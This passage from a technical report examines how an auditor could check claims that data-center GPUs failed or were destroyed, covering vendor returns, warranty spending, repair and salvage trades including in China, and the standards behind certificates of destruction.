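If one company in the chain recorded only the model and the date, an auditor would have to guess which of several identical GPUs the record described. A vendor can also close a ticket while the failed GPU is still at the customer's site. Exxact tells staff to close a case "only after disposition is clear", but "disposition" here means the outcome for the customer. Staff can close the case once Exxact receives the failed part, but also once the customer receives a credit or a replacement, or confirms that everything works.

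### Returns in which the vendor finds no fault

Some returned products work normally when the vendor tests them. Exxact puts these cases in a separate category, "No Trouble Found RMA", and mentions systems that passed its tests although customers' accounts of the symptoms were credible. It cites four such tickets as examples but gives no total, so nobody can calculate what share of returns they make up. There seems to be no public figure for data-center GPUs either. Such a figure would indicate how often operators' own diagnoses are wrong.

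A clean result has several innocent explanations. The fault may have been in the server, as with the PCIe retimers that Dell blames for many cases where a server doesn't detect a GPU. The fault may appear only after hours of heavy work, or the test may not cover it. NVIDIA asks for details of failures that its diagnostic missed so that it can improve the test. An operator in a hurry may also find it cheaper to replace a GPU than to investigate.

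When a GPU reported dead passes the vendor's tests, the report was wrong, but this is little evidence of fraud, since an owner who wanted to hide a working chip would not send it to NVIDIA. Such returns matter more for the totals. Suppose an owner reports 800 deaths, the vendor receives all 800 GPUs, and a fifth of them pass its tests. The owner has accounted for every GPU, but 160 of them still work, and somebody else may soon be using them. An auditor who struck all 800 serial numbers off the list would miss those 160.

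### Failed chips that never reach the vendor

Many failed chips leave no return record because no warranty covers them. NVIDIA sells DGX support in three-, four- or five-year terms, with annual renewals. Once support ends, an owner has little reason to send a dead GPU back. Support also does not transfer to a new owner, so the buyer of a used system may have no claim even if the chip is fairly new.

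Other owners keep the failed part while the warranty is still in force. Banks, governments and other customers with secrets have long paid to keep failed disk drives, and vendors now offer similar terms for GPUs. Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024) sets out one such contract. If Dell's technician decides that a GPU needs replacing under warranty, Dell sends a new one and the customer keeps the old one. The main terms are:

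- The customer buys a separate contract for each server, and each contract covers one repair during its term.
- The customer may keep at most 5% of the GPUs in all the servers under contract, with a minimum of one. After that, every defective GPU must go back to Dell.
- The customer must report each failure. Only if Dell asks must the customer provide the part's identification or enough detail to confirm the failure.
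- The customer promises to retain physical control of the part and is responsible for any disposal or destruction. Dell's service includes neither.
- Customers may not keep parts that Dell recalls for safety reasons or replaces on its own initiative.
- Dell may cancel if requests for replacements "materially exceed the standard failure rates", which it constantly monitors.

This arrangement is poorly suited to checking a claim that a GPU has failed. Dell records a failure and a replacement, but it never examines the old GPU, and the contract does not provide for anyone to check later that the customer still has it.

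The 5% limit is also generous. An owner with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 Dell servers, all under contract, would have about 2,500 GPU failures in three years at the Delta cluster's replacement rate of about 0.82% a year. That is half the cap of 5,000. If failures are random, the limit of one repair per server would require the owner to return only about a tenth of the 2,500, and it could legitimately keep the rest. Falsely reporting another 2,500 failures would double the owner's apparent failure rate, and Dell might well notice. Dell's monitoring therefore limits false claims more than the cap does. Dell's failure statistics would also be useful to an auditor, who otherwise has to rely on published data from a few clusters.

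NVIDIA offers something similar for its own servers. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023), a datasheet for the DGX A100 and H100, describes a comprehensive version that lets customers keep defective media "in all components within the covered system". This presumably includes GPUs, since they contain memory, but the datasheet doesn't name them. The security argument for keeping a GPU is weaker than for keeping a drive, because HBM loses its contents without power, but a customer with the contract doesn't have to make that argument. A later section covers export rules, which can legally require a replaced part to be returned or destroyed.

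Some operators design their own chips, so they have no outside vendor to return them to. Google designs its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, and both run large numbers of them in their own data centers. If Google reported that a TPU had died, the failure report would come from another department of Google. An auditor could not give that report as much weight as one from an independent vendor, however thorough the engineers were. Manufacturing partners may see some of the failed chips, but their contracts are not public.

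### What warranty spending reveals

Individual returns are secret, but NVIDIA's public accounts show the money it sets aside for expected returns and warranty repairs, which it draws on as claims arrive. The table uses figures from NVIDIA (2026), its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026. The April-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the July-quarter figures.

| Quarter ending | Set aside | Spent | Reserve at end | Spent as share of revenue |
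|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $870m | $80m | $2,080m | 0.18% |
| July 2025 | $220m | $156m | $2,144m | 0.33% |
| April 2026 | $329m | $188m | $2,948m | 0.23% |
| July 2026 | $391m | $401m | $2,938m | 0.42% |

PC Gamer's *Nvidia spent 1003 percent more on warranty claims in 2025* puts Nvidia's claims in the last three months of 2025 at $511 million. Claims for the whole year rose to $894 million, from $81 million in 2024, according to BGR's *Nvidia's Newest GPUs Are Costing 1,000% More In Warranty Claims*. AMD's claims grew by only 116%, according to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026).

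These sums do not give a failure rate, because the claims rate compares dollars of claims with dollars of sales. BGR misreads the rate of 0.90% at the end of 2025 as nearly one claim for every hundred GPUs sold. That figure is close to Delta's yearly replacement rate for H100s only by coincidence. Sales growth also distorts the claims rate, because claims concern products from earlier periods. If the claims of July 2026 were all for GPUs that NVIDIA had sold a year before, they should be compared with the revenue of July 2025, which would give a rate of 0.86% instead of 0.42%.

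The number of GPUs this spending covered is just as uncertain. If an average claim cost NVIDIA $5,000, the $401 million would cover about 80,000 claims, and at $40,000 it would cover about 10,000. PC Gamer attributes the increase in 2025 to higher prices for GPU products, which would raise spending without any change in reliability. A defect in one product could also raise spending. NVIDIA discloses only that the money it set aside related mainly to its Compute & Networking segment, which also includes network equipment and products for cars. Some of the spending may have paid to replace GPUs that customers kept. An auditor would need counts by model and customer, which NVIDIA could presumably compile but does not publish.

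### How independent the vendor is

A vendor's receipt and failure report deserve more weight than anything in the owner's files, because the vendor has the hardware and the tools to test it, and loses money on a false warranty claim. NVIDIA can also unlock its test ports, so it could compare a die's ECID with a factory record and catch the kind of board swap described in the previous section. Its public guides do not indicate that it makes this comparison on ordinary returns.

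However, NVIDIA has a fairly weak financial motive to look closely at returns. Warranty claims cost it less than half a percent of revenue in the July quarter, while losing a large customer would cost far more. In the quarter to April 2026, three direct customers accounted for 54% of its revenue. NVIDIA also has money at stake in its customers' success. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with data-center leases in Ohio for an affiliate of OpenAI, and in return the site will host almost exclusively NVIDIA's AI hardware.

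NVIDIA staff are more likely to accept a plausible log from an important customer, or neglect to pursue a failed GPU that should have come back months ago, than to forge a receipt. Forgery would carry a large legal risk and require employees at NVIDIA's contractors to go along. An auditor can reduce the risk of lax checking by getting the records directly from the vendor and asking for the warehouse entry and the test report as well as the RMA number. The serial number should come from the board that arrived, since a clerk could otherwise have copied it from the customer's request.

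A missing return can also be revealing. Even a used H100 is valuable, so an owner with a valid warranty would normally want a free replacement. The vendor will have a record of that replacement even if the contract lets the owner keep the failed part. If an owner reports that 500 GPUs failed under warranty but the vendor has replaced only 80, an auditor should ask why the owner apparently gave up 420 free replacements.

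## Repaired and refurbished chips that return to use

Independent firms now repair data-center GPUs, so a chip that really failed can be back in use a month later. An owner may pass up a free replacement because one of these firms has repaired the chip.

### Faults that a workshop can fix

Some GPUs that seem dead need no repair. One Supermicro customer replaced the H100s in a server with H200s, which then neither powered on nor appeared in nvidia-smi. Supermicro pointed to the old power cables, which support 450 watts, while each H200 needs 600.

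3dtested's *Busted 12VHPWR connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* describes an H200 that would not power on because pins in its power connector were bent. Somebody had probably pushed the cable in too hard. An independent technician got the GPU working again.

Ensei's *Datacenter GPU Repair*, the sales page of a Hong Kong company with a workshop in Japan, lists the faults that the company offers to fix on H100s and H200s:

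- blown voltage regulators and other power parts
- solder joints that have cracked from repeated heating and cooling
- broken traces, the copper lines that carry signals across the board
- bent pins and damaged connectors
- failed HBM stacks.

Ensei charges $2,000 to $8,000 and promises to finish in one or two weeks. It turns away boards with cracked substrates or severe corrosion. It does not publish how many GPUs it has repaired or how often it succeeds. Replacing a fan is simpler, and NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* covers it.

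Memory is the most doubtful item on Ensei's list. A gaming card's memory chips sit separately on the circuit board, so a technician can resolder or replace them one at a time. *RTX 5060 Ti survives car crash after being bent in half* (Nasir, 2026) describes a card that returned to full performance after such a repair, and *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery* (Tom's Hardware) describes a similar case. An accelerator's HBM is much harder to reach because it shares an interposer, a thin connecting layer, with the compute die (AI Frontiers, *High-Bandwidth Memory*). More than 1,000 wires join each stack of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, to the processor (SemiAnalysis, *Scaling the Memory Wall*).

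Some evidence suggests that workshops can at least remove HBM. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* reports that workshops in Shenzhen take HBM3E out of packages built to smuggle it into China, and sell it for about $4,000 a stack. The president of Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design firm, had called such recovery impossible. However, many of the stacks break, and the workshops throw away the processor, which a repairer would have to keep in working order. Ensei's claim that it can replace single stacks is therefore plausible but unproven. Whether single stacks can be replaced affects how many failures are permanent, since HBM caused about a third of the GPU-related interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training job.

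A chip with a damaged die usually can't return to use. In 3dtested's *GPU surgeon attempts to rescue fatally bent RTX 4090*, a short circuit in a power component had destroyed the die, and an experienced technician gave up on the repair. A burnt power connector destroyed both the die and the memory of another gaming card, according to TweakTown's *Vietnamese repair shop received an RTX 5090 with its 16-pin connector blown*. Both cards failed in the same part of the board as the H200 with the bent pins, so an inspector can't tell from a ruined connector whether the die still works.

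A card that a technician declares unrepairable may still be repairable later. Tom's Hardware's *‘Never in your life buy a 5090 Founders Edition’* describes a card that a technician wrote off because nobody sold a replacement for one internal connector. 3dtested's *$10,000 RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell workstation GPU reportedly snaps* reports that the same problem left a $10,000 workstation GPU useless. The dies on these cards may well be sound, and either card could return to use if the part became available. An auditor who is told that a card is unrepairable should ask which component failed.

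Repair firms could provide that information fairly cheaply. Ensei charges $350 to diagnose a GPU and supply a failure report with X-ray images, whether or not the customer orders a repair. At that price, reports on 800 dead GPUs would cost $280,000, about as much as ten new H100s. But the firm would be working for the owner, so the auditor would want to choose the firm and check that it examined the right chips.

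### Refurbishment by the vendor

A failure under warranty may not reduce the owner's computing power for long. 中华网's *CoreWeave证实A100可服役至2029年，GPU寿命远超市场预期* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Matt Rowe, an executive at the cloud company Lambda, who says that people worried about aging GPUs often forget the warranty. It usually lasts five years, and the owner of a failed GPU gets a new one. (Other industry sources give three years as normal.)

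Suppose an owner with 1,000 chips correctly reports ten failures and receives ten replacements. The vendor's contractor repairs six of the failed modules, which go to other customers as spares. The owner still has 1,000 working chips, and six of the ten that failed are running elsewhere. An auditor who subtracted all ten failures would undercount the owner's working chips by ten and the world's by six.

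There seems to be no public account of how NVIDIA labels refurbished modules. If a module keeps its serial number, a number on the list of dead chips will reappear under a new owner, and the vendor can use its repair record to explain why. If the module gets a new number, the old one will stay on the list forever and the module will look like a new product. The die's ECID would still link the two numbers if the vendor had recorded it. The service history probably stays with the vendor, since the next customer has no obvious need to know about earlier faults.

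### The repair trade in China

The main evidence of a large independent repair trade is BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters investigation from July 2025. The United States has banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China since September 2022, and NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips there. Chinese law does not forbid buying, selling or repairing them. Two firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen small companies offered repairs, though not necessarily all in Shenzhen. Both firms said they mostly repaired H100s, but also A100s and other chips.

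A co-owner of the first firm said it had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began repairing AI chips in late 2024. The owners then set up a separate company for this work, which was repairing up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the problem. Its social media advertising showed a room with space for 256 servers, where it simulates customers' data centers to test its repairs. At eight GPUs per server, the room could hold 2,048 GPUs, enough for a useful AI cluster.

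In 2025, the second firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It said it could repair up to 200 a month, for about 10% of a GPU's original price. The services generally included software tests, fan repairs, work on circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

All these figures come from the firms' own representatives, who spoke anonymously. They gave upper limits, not averages, and no success rates. NVIDIA told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". NVIDIA has an obvious interest in that view, and the firms' customers apparently thought repairs were worth paying for.

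Together, the two firms would repair at most 8,400 chips a year, and failure rates offer a rough check on whether that is believable. At the Delta cluster's replacement rate of 0.82% a year, it would take about a million H100s to produce that many failures. But industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, which implies a rate of 20–50% a year. At that rate, 17,000 to 42,000 chips would be enough. The higher rate is easier to believe for chips that have run day and night for years without the vendor's support, and it presumably includes faults as small as a broken fan. The firms may also have exaggerated their volumes.

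### Why old chips are worth repairing

There seems to be no newer count of repairs in China, but higher prices in 2026 gave owners more reason to order them. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per GPU, up from about $3,400. The first Shenzhen firm's repair charges would have been 41–82% of the old price per GPU but are 14–27% of the new one. Broken A100s that were scrap one year could thus be worth repairing the next.

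Black-market prices are approximate. *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* (Thubron) put a single A100 at $20,000 to $30,000 in July 2025, and an H100 at $45,000 to $53,000. Repair was already a bargain at those prices. The newest hardware costs even more. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that servers with NVIDIA's B300 cost up to $3.4 million in China, five to six times the US price.

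Old chips have also kept their value outside China. 中华网 reports that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, about nine years after the model's launch. An auditor therefore can't assume a chip that failed in its fourth year is too old for anyone to want back.

### Salvage from dead boards

A chip can also return to use through salvage, in which a workshop moves a working die or memory from a dead board to another one. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a report based on visits to Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, describes independent repair shops that do this with export-controlled GPUs. Some shops give the GPU more memory than NVIDIA's version had.

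The most detailed individual cases concern gaming cards. The blog post *RTX 3080 Ti Resurrected* (raqeemtech, 2026) reports that a Chinese repairer moved a card's die to another circuit board instead of scrapping the card, because the original board was too badly cracked and burnt to fix safely. Such work can easily go wrong. In Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic*, a skilled technician with a donor board succeeded only after a long struggle.

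Some workshops may nevertheless move dies between boards in bulk. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarizes a report that Chinese workshops move dies and memory from RTX 5090 gaming cards to boards suited to servers, at an estimated rate of thousands of cards a day. The estimate rests on leaked footage, and the cards were not dead. If it is even roughly right, though, workshops in China can move dies at factory scale, and a dead board is weak evidence that its die won't be reused.

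GamersNexus also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships only the GPUs to China, in breach of US export law. The rest of each card, possibly including its serial number, can stay in the country. Nasir (2026), in *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, describes a card sold with a piece of plastic in place of the die. An owner could present a similar board to an inspector as a dead chip. The inspector would have to look under the cooler, and perhaps take an X-ray, to notice that the die was missing.

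An accelerator with a dead die may still contain valuable memory. An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, which at $4,000 each would be worth $24,000 if they all survived removal. The recovered stacks could go into another accelerator, so an owner who truthfully reports an H200 as dead and sells it for its memory could still add to someone else's computing power.

### Records that allow for a return

Published failure data can leave out repairs. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the Titan supercomputer, counts 1,127 GPUs that fell off the bus and 3,093 with uncorrectable memory errors, out of 19,319. A GPU node on Titan could fail several times, but the study uses only the first failure of each GPU, as does *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations*. That is sensible for estimating how long GPUs last, but an auditor's list that stopped at the first failure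 would not show which chips returned to use.

"Failed" therefore has to be a reversible status, and each change needs a date and the name of whoever reported it. Owners also need to be able to report repairs without penalty, or they will have a reason to leave repaired chips unreported. The table shows what an auditor could expect to find after each kind of return. Its entries are mostly inferences and assume that the attestation key is in the die.

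| What happened | Board serial number | ECID and attestation key | Likely record outside the owner's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair at the owner's site | Same | Same | Repair firm's report |
| Repair at an outside workshop | Same | Same | Repair report and waybill |
| Refurbishment by the vendor | Same or new | Same, unless the vendor replaced the package | Vendor's repair and stock entries |
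| Die moved to another board | The other board's | Same | Perhaps an invoice |
| Memory taken from a dead chip | Stays with the remains | Stay with the remains | Perhaps none |

Repairs at the owner's site leave the least evidence. Ensei offers to send an engineer anywhere in the world and advertises "no chain-of-custody headaches", because the boards never leave the customer's data center. This is a drawback for an auditor, because no carrier or warehouse has a record that the chip was taken apart or that it works again.

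When a chip does return, its stored running time can help to check the gap in its log. Suppose a log ends on 3 March, the owner reports a failure, and a new log begins on 2 April with the same attestation key. The board's memory showed 9,000 running hours in early March. If it now shows 9,040, the repair firm's tests could explain the difference. If it shows 9,600, the chip probably spent most of the month computing without a log. (This assumes that nobody has rewritten the counter.)

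If a dead chip's identifier turns up again, that is evidence that the chip has returned to use, even if nobody reported a repair. Apple devices that should have been destroyed were discovered this way, as a later section describes. A fresh signature from the chip's attestation key is better evidence than a serial number. If the owner had reported the chip destroyed, the signature shows that the report was false. After a report of failure alone, the owner should explain how the chip came back into use, and a repair invoice may be enough.

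Not seeing a chip again proves much less than seeing it, because an owner can keep a repaired chip away from NVIDIA's attestation service or have its die moved to a donor board. To confirm that a chip is still dead, the auditor has to examine the same hardware again or get good evidence that it was destroyed.

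## What a certificate of destruction attests

An owner who says a chip no longer exists will usually offer a certificate of destruction, a signed statement by a disposal firm that it destroyed the listed items. These firms are part of the IT asset disposition (ITAD) industry, which collects, wipes, resells, recycles and destroys retired computing equipment. An accurate certificate rules out later repair, so it can establish that a chip will never compute again, but not when it stopped. If an owner reports that a chip failed in March and the firm shreds it in November, the chip may have run without a log for eight months.

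### From the rack to the certificate

Britain has unusually detailed public rules for this process. ADISA certifies ITAD firms, and its *ICT Asset Recovery Standard 8.0 Part 1* (2026) sets out the scope of its scheme. *ICT Asset Recovery Standard 8.0 Part 2* (2026) contains the criteria that firms must meet.

Suppose an owner retires 50 servers with eight GPUs each. The table follows the 400 GPUs to the certificate. Its entries for the rack, sorting and settlement are inferences about ordinary practice.

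| Stage | What somebody counts | Earlier count to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory at the rack | Ideally 50 server and 400 GPU serial numbers | Owner's asset register and usage logs |
| Collection | Boxes, items by type, or serial numbers | Inventory at the rack |
| Stop at a depot | At most, boxes or pallets | Collection count |
| Receipt at the firm | Boxes, then individual items | Collection count |
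| Sorting | Items for resale and items for scrap | Receipt list |
| Destruction | Items, or their weight | Scrap list |
| Settlement report | Items sold, prices and fees | Receipt list |
| Certificate | Items destroyed | Scrap list, and ideally the inventory at the rack |

ADISA's three service levels differ in what the customer and driver sign for. At the lowest level, they sign for a number of boxes or pallets, and at the middle level, for a number of items of each type, such as 20 PCs. At the highest level, they sign for a list of serial numbers or similar identifiers, which the firm checks again on receipt and at the end of the process. Below the highest level, the firm first lists items individually at its own site, within 72 hours of receipt at the lowest level and 24 hours at the middle one.

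Suppose somebody takes four GPUs out of the servers before the owner seals the boxes. At the lowest level, 50 boxes leave and 50 arrive, so the counts agree. The firm's first individual list may not reveal the loss either, because it may contain only servers. ADISA gives processor, memory and storage as the typical specification to record for a machine, and does not mention GPUs. The only way to notice the loss is to compare GPU serial numbers from the rack with those at the firm.

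The transport rules are stricter than the counting rules. The person releasing the load, the driver and the employee who receives it all sign the paperwork, and the firm keeps collection records for seven years. Its vehicles carry GPS trackers, and their route history is kept for at least six months. Depots run by other companies may not repack a load unless it is unsafe. An auditor could use these records to check that a truck went straight from the data center to the firm, but not that it carried a particular GPU.

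If the customer delivers the equipment, ADISA's chain of custody starts only when the firm receives it. This is reasonable for a customer protecting its own data, but an auditor would have only the customer's word for everything that happened before that.

The firm also removes asset tags and other marks that could identify the customer, even ones etched into the casing. The manufacturer's serial number should remain. But if the owner's logs list machines by asset tag, somebody has to record which tag belonged to which serial number before the equipment leaves.

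During sorting, the firm decides what it can sell. ADISA distinguishes the transfer of custody, when the firm becomes responsible for the equipment, from the transfer of ownership, which typically comes once the parties have confirmed its value. A failed GPU may therefore become the ITAD firm's property and go to a repair shop. The settlement report, which accounts to the customer for sales and fees, should list it as sold. The customer has a financial reason to check that report but much less reason to check the scrap list, which is where a dishonest firm would put a working GPU that it meant to sell for itself. (The next section covers false certificates and missing goods.)

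In the example, the settlement report might show 300 GPUs sold and the certificate 96 destroyed. Both documents could be accurate and still leave four GPUs unaccounted for.

### What a good certificate contains

The main American reference for certificates is SP 800-88, a guide to sanitization, or making the data on storage media unrecoverable. The current revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), came out in September. The July public draft, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), recommends a certificate for each item and lists what it should record. According to Blancco, which sells erasure software, the final version has a similar list. The table compares the draft's list with what an auditor would need for a dead accelerator.

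| Field | In the draft's list? | Use for a claimed chip death |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and model | Yes | Excludes a cheaper board |
| Serial number | Yes | Links the certificate to the log |
| Owner's property number | Yes, if there is one | Links the certificate to the owner's inventory |
| Method, technique and tool | Yes | Shows whether anyone could repair or salvage the chip |
| Date and place | Yes | Limits how long the chip could have run unseen |
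| Name and signature of whoever verified the result | Yes | Gives the auditor somebody to question |
| Independent witness | No | Adds a statement from outside the firm |
| ECID of each compute die | No | Exposes a die moved from another board |
| Condition on arrival | No | Shows whether the die and memory were still present |

An owner's employees can also fill in such a certificate, because the guide is for organizations that sanitize their own media as well as those that hire someone to do it. An auditor should treat a certificate they fill in as another statement by the owner.

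Oracle's sample certificate for wiping a server gives the chassis number, the start and end times, and a table with the type, model and serial number of each erased component. A certificate for accelerators could list a server's eight GPUs in the same way, so that an auditor could see which parts left with which machine. Large customers can insist on such details. *Secure Sanitisation and Destruction* (2023), a standard from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, has an appendix of criteria for destruction certificates.

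Some certificates cover a batch or a weight instead, such as "one pallet of circuit boards" or "1,000 kg of electronic scrap". A batch certificate can support a total if somebody counted the batch, but it can't show that a particular chip was destroyed. A weight certificate is even weaker evidence. Suppose GPU modules weigh 2 kg each and a firm certifies 1,000 kg, the weight of 500 modules. If its scale is accurate to 1%, five modules could be missing without anyone noticing. At the $18,500 that Cao and colleagues found for a used H100, five working modules would be worth $92,500. A thief could take far more and make up the weight with old power supplies.

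Certificates of destruction cover only the items someone listed, even when every certificate is complete. NIST warns that if tracking of storage media breaks down before they reach the place of sanitization, the records show only that specific items were sanitized, not that all of them were. Its guide therefore recommends recording each item when it enters the organization, when it leaves its last place of use, and when it arrives for sanitization. An auditor of accelerators needs the same three records and the usage log.

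### What the standards require and who audits them

Disposal firms often advertise several standards at once, and these differ in purpose and in who checks compliance.

| Standard | Main purpose | Who checks disposal firms |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-88 | Guidance on sanitizing storage media | No audit of its own |
| IEEE 2883 | Sanitization techniques for each type of storage | No audit of its own |
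| NAID AAA | Secure destruction of data | Auditors sent by i-SIGMA, a trade association |
| R2v3 | Responsible reuse and recycling | Independent certification bodies |
| e-Stewards | Recycling without exports of hazardous waste | Independent certification bodies |
| ADISA 8.0 | Data protection during disposal | ADISA, with approval from two British authorities |

The current revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) no longer describes techniques for each type of media, apart from erasing encryption keys. Instead, it refers organizations to IEEE 2883, specifications from the National Security Agency (NSA) or another standard that the organization has approved. A certificate that mentions "NIST 800-88" therefore describes the method a firm says it used and does not mean that NIST has inspected the firm.

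NAID AAA certification involves inspections, some unannounced. The Basel Action Network, the environmental group behind e-Stewards, requires its certified recyclers to hold NAID AAA as well, so for data destruction the two certifications largely rely on the same audit.

The nonprofit SERI runs R2v3, the third version of a standard for electronics recyclers. According to SERI's *R2v3 The Next Evolution of the R2 Standard* (2021), certified facilities must keep detailed records of the equipment, components and materials that enter, pass through and leave, with a summary report of all incoming and outgoing transactions. SERI (2022) requires software erasure to be done with an application that records the result for each unique identifier. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, adds that a simple spreadsheet is not an acceptable record of such an erasure.

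R2v3 also covers the companies that receive equipment from a certified recycler. According to NSF, which certifies recyclers, these companies must hold the certification themselves or meet a set of checks. If an uncertified company sanitizes data, an independent auditor must inspect the company, and SERI's *Data Sanitization Audits and Training* specifies the training the auditor needs. Such rules would help to trace accelerators, since a failed GPU may pass through several companies after leaving its owner.

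ADISA's certification starts with a two-day site audit. The UK's national accreditation body has approved ADISA to certify firms, and its data-protection regulator approved the scheme in July 2021, according to the ICO's *ADISA ICT Asset Recovery Certification 8.0*. A firm may depart from the transport rules for awkward jobs, such as collections from people who work at home, if the customer consents in writing. ADISA's auditors accept such exceptions in up to 10% of the work they sample, but never for customers at the highest service level.

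A firm that has passed one of these audits probably has locked rooms, vetted staff and a working inventory system, and a certificate from it deserves more weight than one from an unknown scrap dealer. But the auditors examine procedures and samples and do not confirm the certificate for a particular GPU. ADISA explicitly offers customers of certified firms no guarantee.

### Whether any standard covers a GPU board

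None of these standards appears to require proof, by serial number, that a firm destroyed a particular accelerator. They are meant to protect data on storage media, and an accelerator holds little data once the power is off.

The guidance in SP 800-88 could apply to GPUs, but it gives firms a reason to skip them. The July draft counts both RAM and read-only memory as storage media, and a GPU board contains both. But it advises organizations to concentrate on memory that keeps its contents without power, which excludes HBM. It also allows organizations to do without certificates when they have many items and the data is "of very low confidentiality", a description that fits a pallet of dead GPUs well.

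R2v3 is more open to interpretation. SERI's *Guidance for Developing an R2v3 Data Sanitization Plan* defines data as private, personally identifiable, confidential, licensed or proprietary information. It treats the manufacturer's drivers and firmware as "general information", which needs no sanitization. A recycler could reasonably decide that the contents of a board's InfoROM, such as its running hours, are not confidential. But SERI's *Identifying Data Storage Devices* warns facilities not to rely only on a manufacturer's product information, so a cautious recycler might reach the opposite conclusion. R2v3's general tracking rules apply to GPUs either way, but SERI's summary of them does not mention serial numbers.

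ADISA comes closest, requiring firms to give every item they process a unique identifier, unless the customer specifies otherwise, and to include serial numbers, makes and models in their reports. A GPU board that arrives on its own should therefore appear by serial number, but one inside a server might not. The certification covers only the sanitization of storage media, so an auditor would have little reason to check what happened to a board without any. Firms must also supply certificates of destruction, but the criteria do not specify their contents.

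ADISA's method of choosing a service level also excludes accelerators that hold no sensitive data from the highest level, at which the customer and the driver must sign for serial numbers. The customer scores its load from 2 to 10, with up to five points for the likely attacker and the customer's appetite for risk, and up to five for the sensitivity and amount of the stored data. The highest level requires a score of at least 9 and a high business impact if the data leaked. Non-confidential data can contribute at most three points, so a load of GPUs with nothing sensitive on them scores at most 8.

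An owner can still ask for serial numbers, since the contract with an ADISA firm must state how detailed the inventory will be. A regulator that wanted evidence about accelerators could require that contract to include a list of GPU serial numbers taken at the rack, the same list taken again on receipt, and a certificate for each board. ITAD firms already do this for disk drives, so the extra cost would probably be small compared with the value of the chips.

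### Shredding destroys the evidence too

Shredding a GPU makes repair impossible. It also tears up the printed serial number, the board's memory, the ECID and the attestation key. Someone examining the fragments could confirm that they came from circuit boards, and perhaps from accelerators, but could hardly tell which ones. Even a laboratory that could read an ECID from its fuses would first have to find the right few millimeters of silicon in a bin of scrap.

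Data-security standards favor small particles because a laboratory might read a large fragment of a disk or memory chip. NIST advises against shredding or pulverizing storage media except for the least sensitive data, because dense media can leave readable pieces. An accelerator needs much less destruction, because a die broken in half can no longer compute. An auditor would therefore prefer large, recognizable remains to the fine particles a security officer would want.

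Partial destruction takes advantage of this difference. A technician could drill or saw through the compute dies and leave the board, with its label, in one piece. An inspector could then see months later that the chip is beyond repair and read the serial number. The cut has to go through the right parts:

- Cutting only the board is not enough, because workshops can move the package to another one.
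- Every compute die needs a hole, and some accelerators have eight.
- The HBM stacks need to go as well, since workshops can salvage some of them.

Similarly, ADISA requires a firm that drills drives to check where the holes are and, on a solid-state drive, to deform every memory cell.

A drilled board could carry a long-dead die swapped in from another board, and drilling will probably make the ECID that would reveal the swap unreadable. Someone therefore has to read the ECID before drilling, if the test port still responds, and then watch the board until it is drilled.

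A witness, either an auditor or someone the auditor chose, would take the cooler off each board, check that the package is present, record the identifiers and watch the destruction. At two minutes per board, 800 boards would take about 27 hours, not counting the time to remove the coolers. The witness has to watch the whole sequence, because if a worker scans 20 labels and then carries the boards into another room, the scan doesn't prove that the firm shredded those boards, only that it had them.

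Video is cheaper, and the standards already use it in some cases. When a firm destroys drives in a truck at the customer's site, the customer can't see inside the truck, which ADISA identifies as an opportunity for theft. At the middle service level, a camera must film the items going into the machine. At the highest level, the firm must also scan or photograph each item, or film it closely enough to show the serial number. The same approach would work for GPUs, provided the video runs without cuts from the shot of each GPU's label until that GPU reaches the blades.

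If an auditor learns of a shredding from a certificate a month later, the footage from the firm's own plant may already be gone. ADISA requires plants to keep footage for only a week, but at the lowest service level a firm may take up to 45 working days from collection to sanitize an item. The auditor would need to request the footage in advance, and could reduce the risk of staged or faked video by watching live and choosing which board the plant shreds next.

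| Approach | Can the chip return to use? | What identifies it afterward | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding, certified by weight | No, if it was in the load | Nothing | Whether it was in the load |
| Shredding after a scan of the label | No, if the scanned board went in | The firm's record | A swap after the scan |
| Drilling the dies and memory | Almost certainly not | Label on the remains | A different die on the board |
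| Drilling or shredding before a witness who has read the ECID | Almost certainly not | The witness's record, plus any remains | The witness's honesty and attention |
| Shredding on continuous video | No, if the film is genuine | Footage, if somebody keeps it | Staged or edited film |

The approaches can be combined. A witness would record the identifiers and watch the drilling, the owner would keep the drilled boards while the auditor inspects a sample, and a recycler would then shred all the boards. This takes some storage space and delays the recovery of metals. The boards might have to stay with the owner rather than the recycler, because SERI forbids R2v3 facilities from storing certain controlled materials for longer than a year, and these probably include circuit boards.

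## Audits and court cases that tested claims of disposal

Apple once checked about 577,000 devices it had sent to a recycler for destruction and found about 100,000 of them still in use. According to Apple, the recycler had issued certificates of destruction for them. The cases in this section concern phones, monitors, printers and software cards rather than AI accelerators, which are harder to find again.

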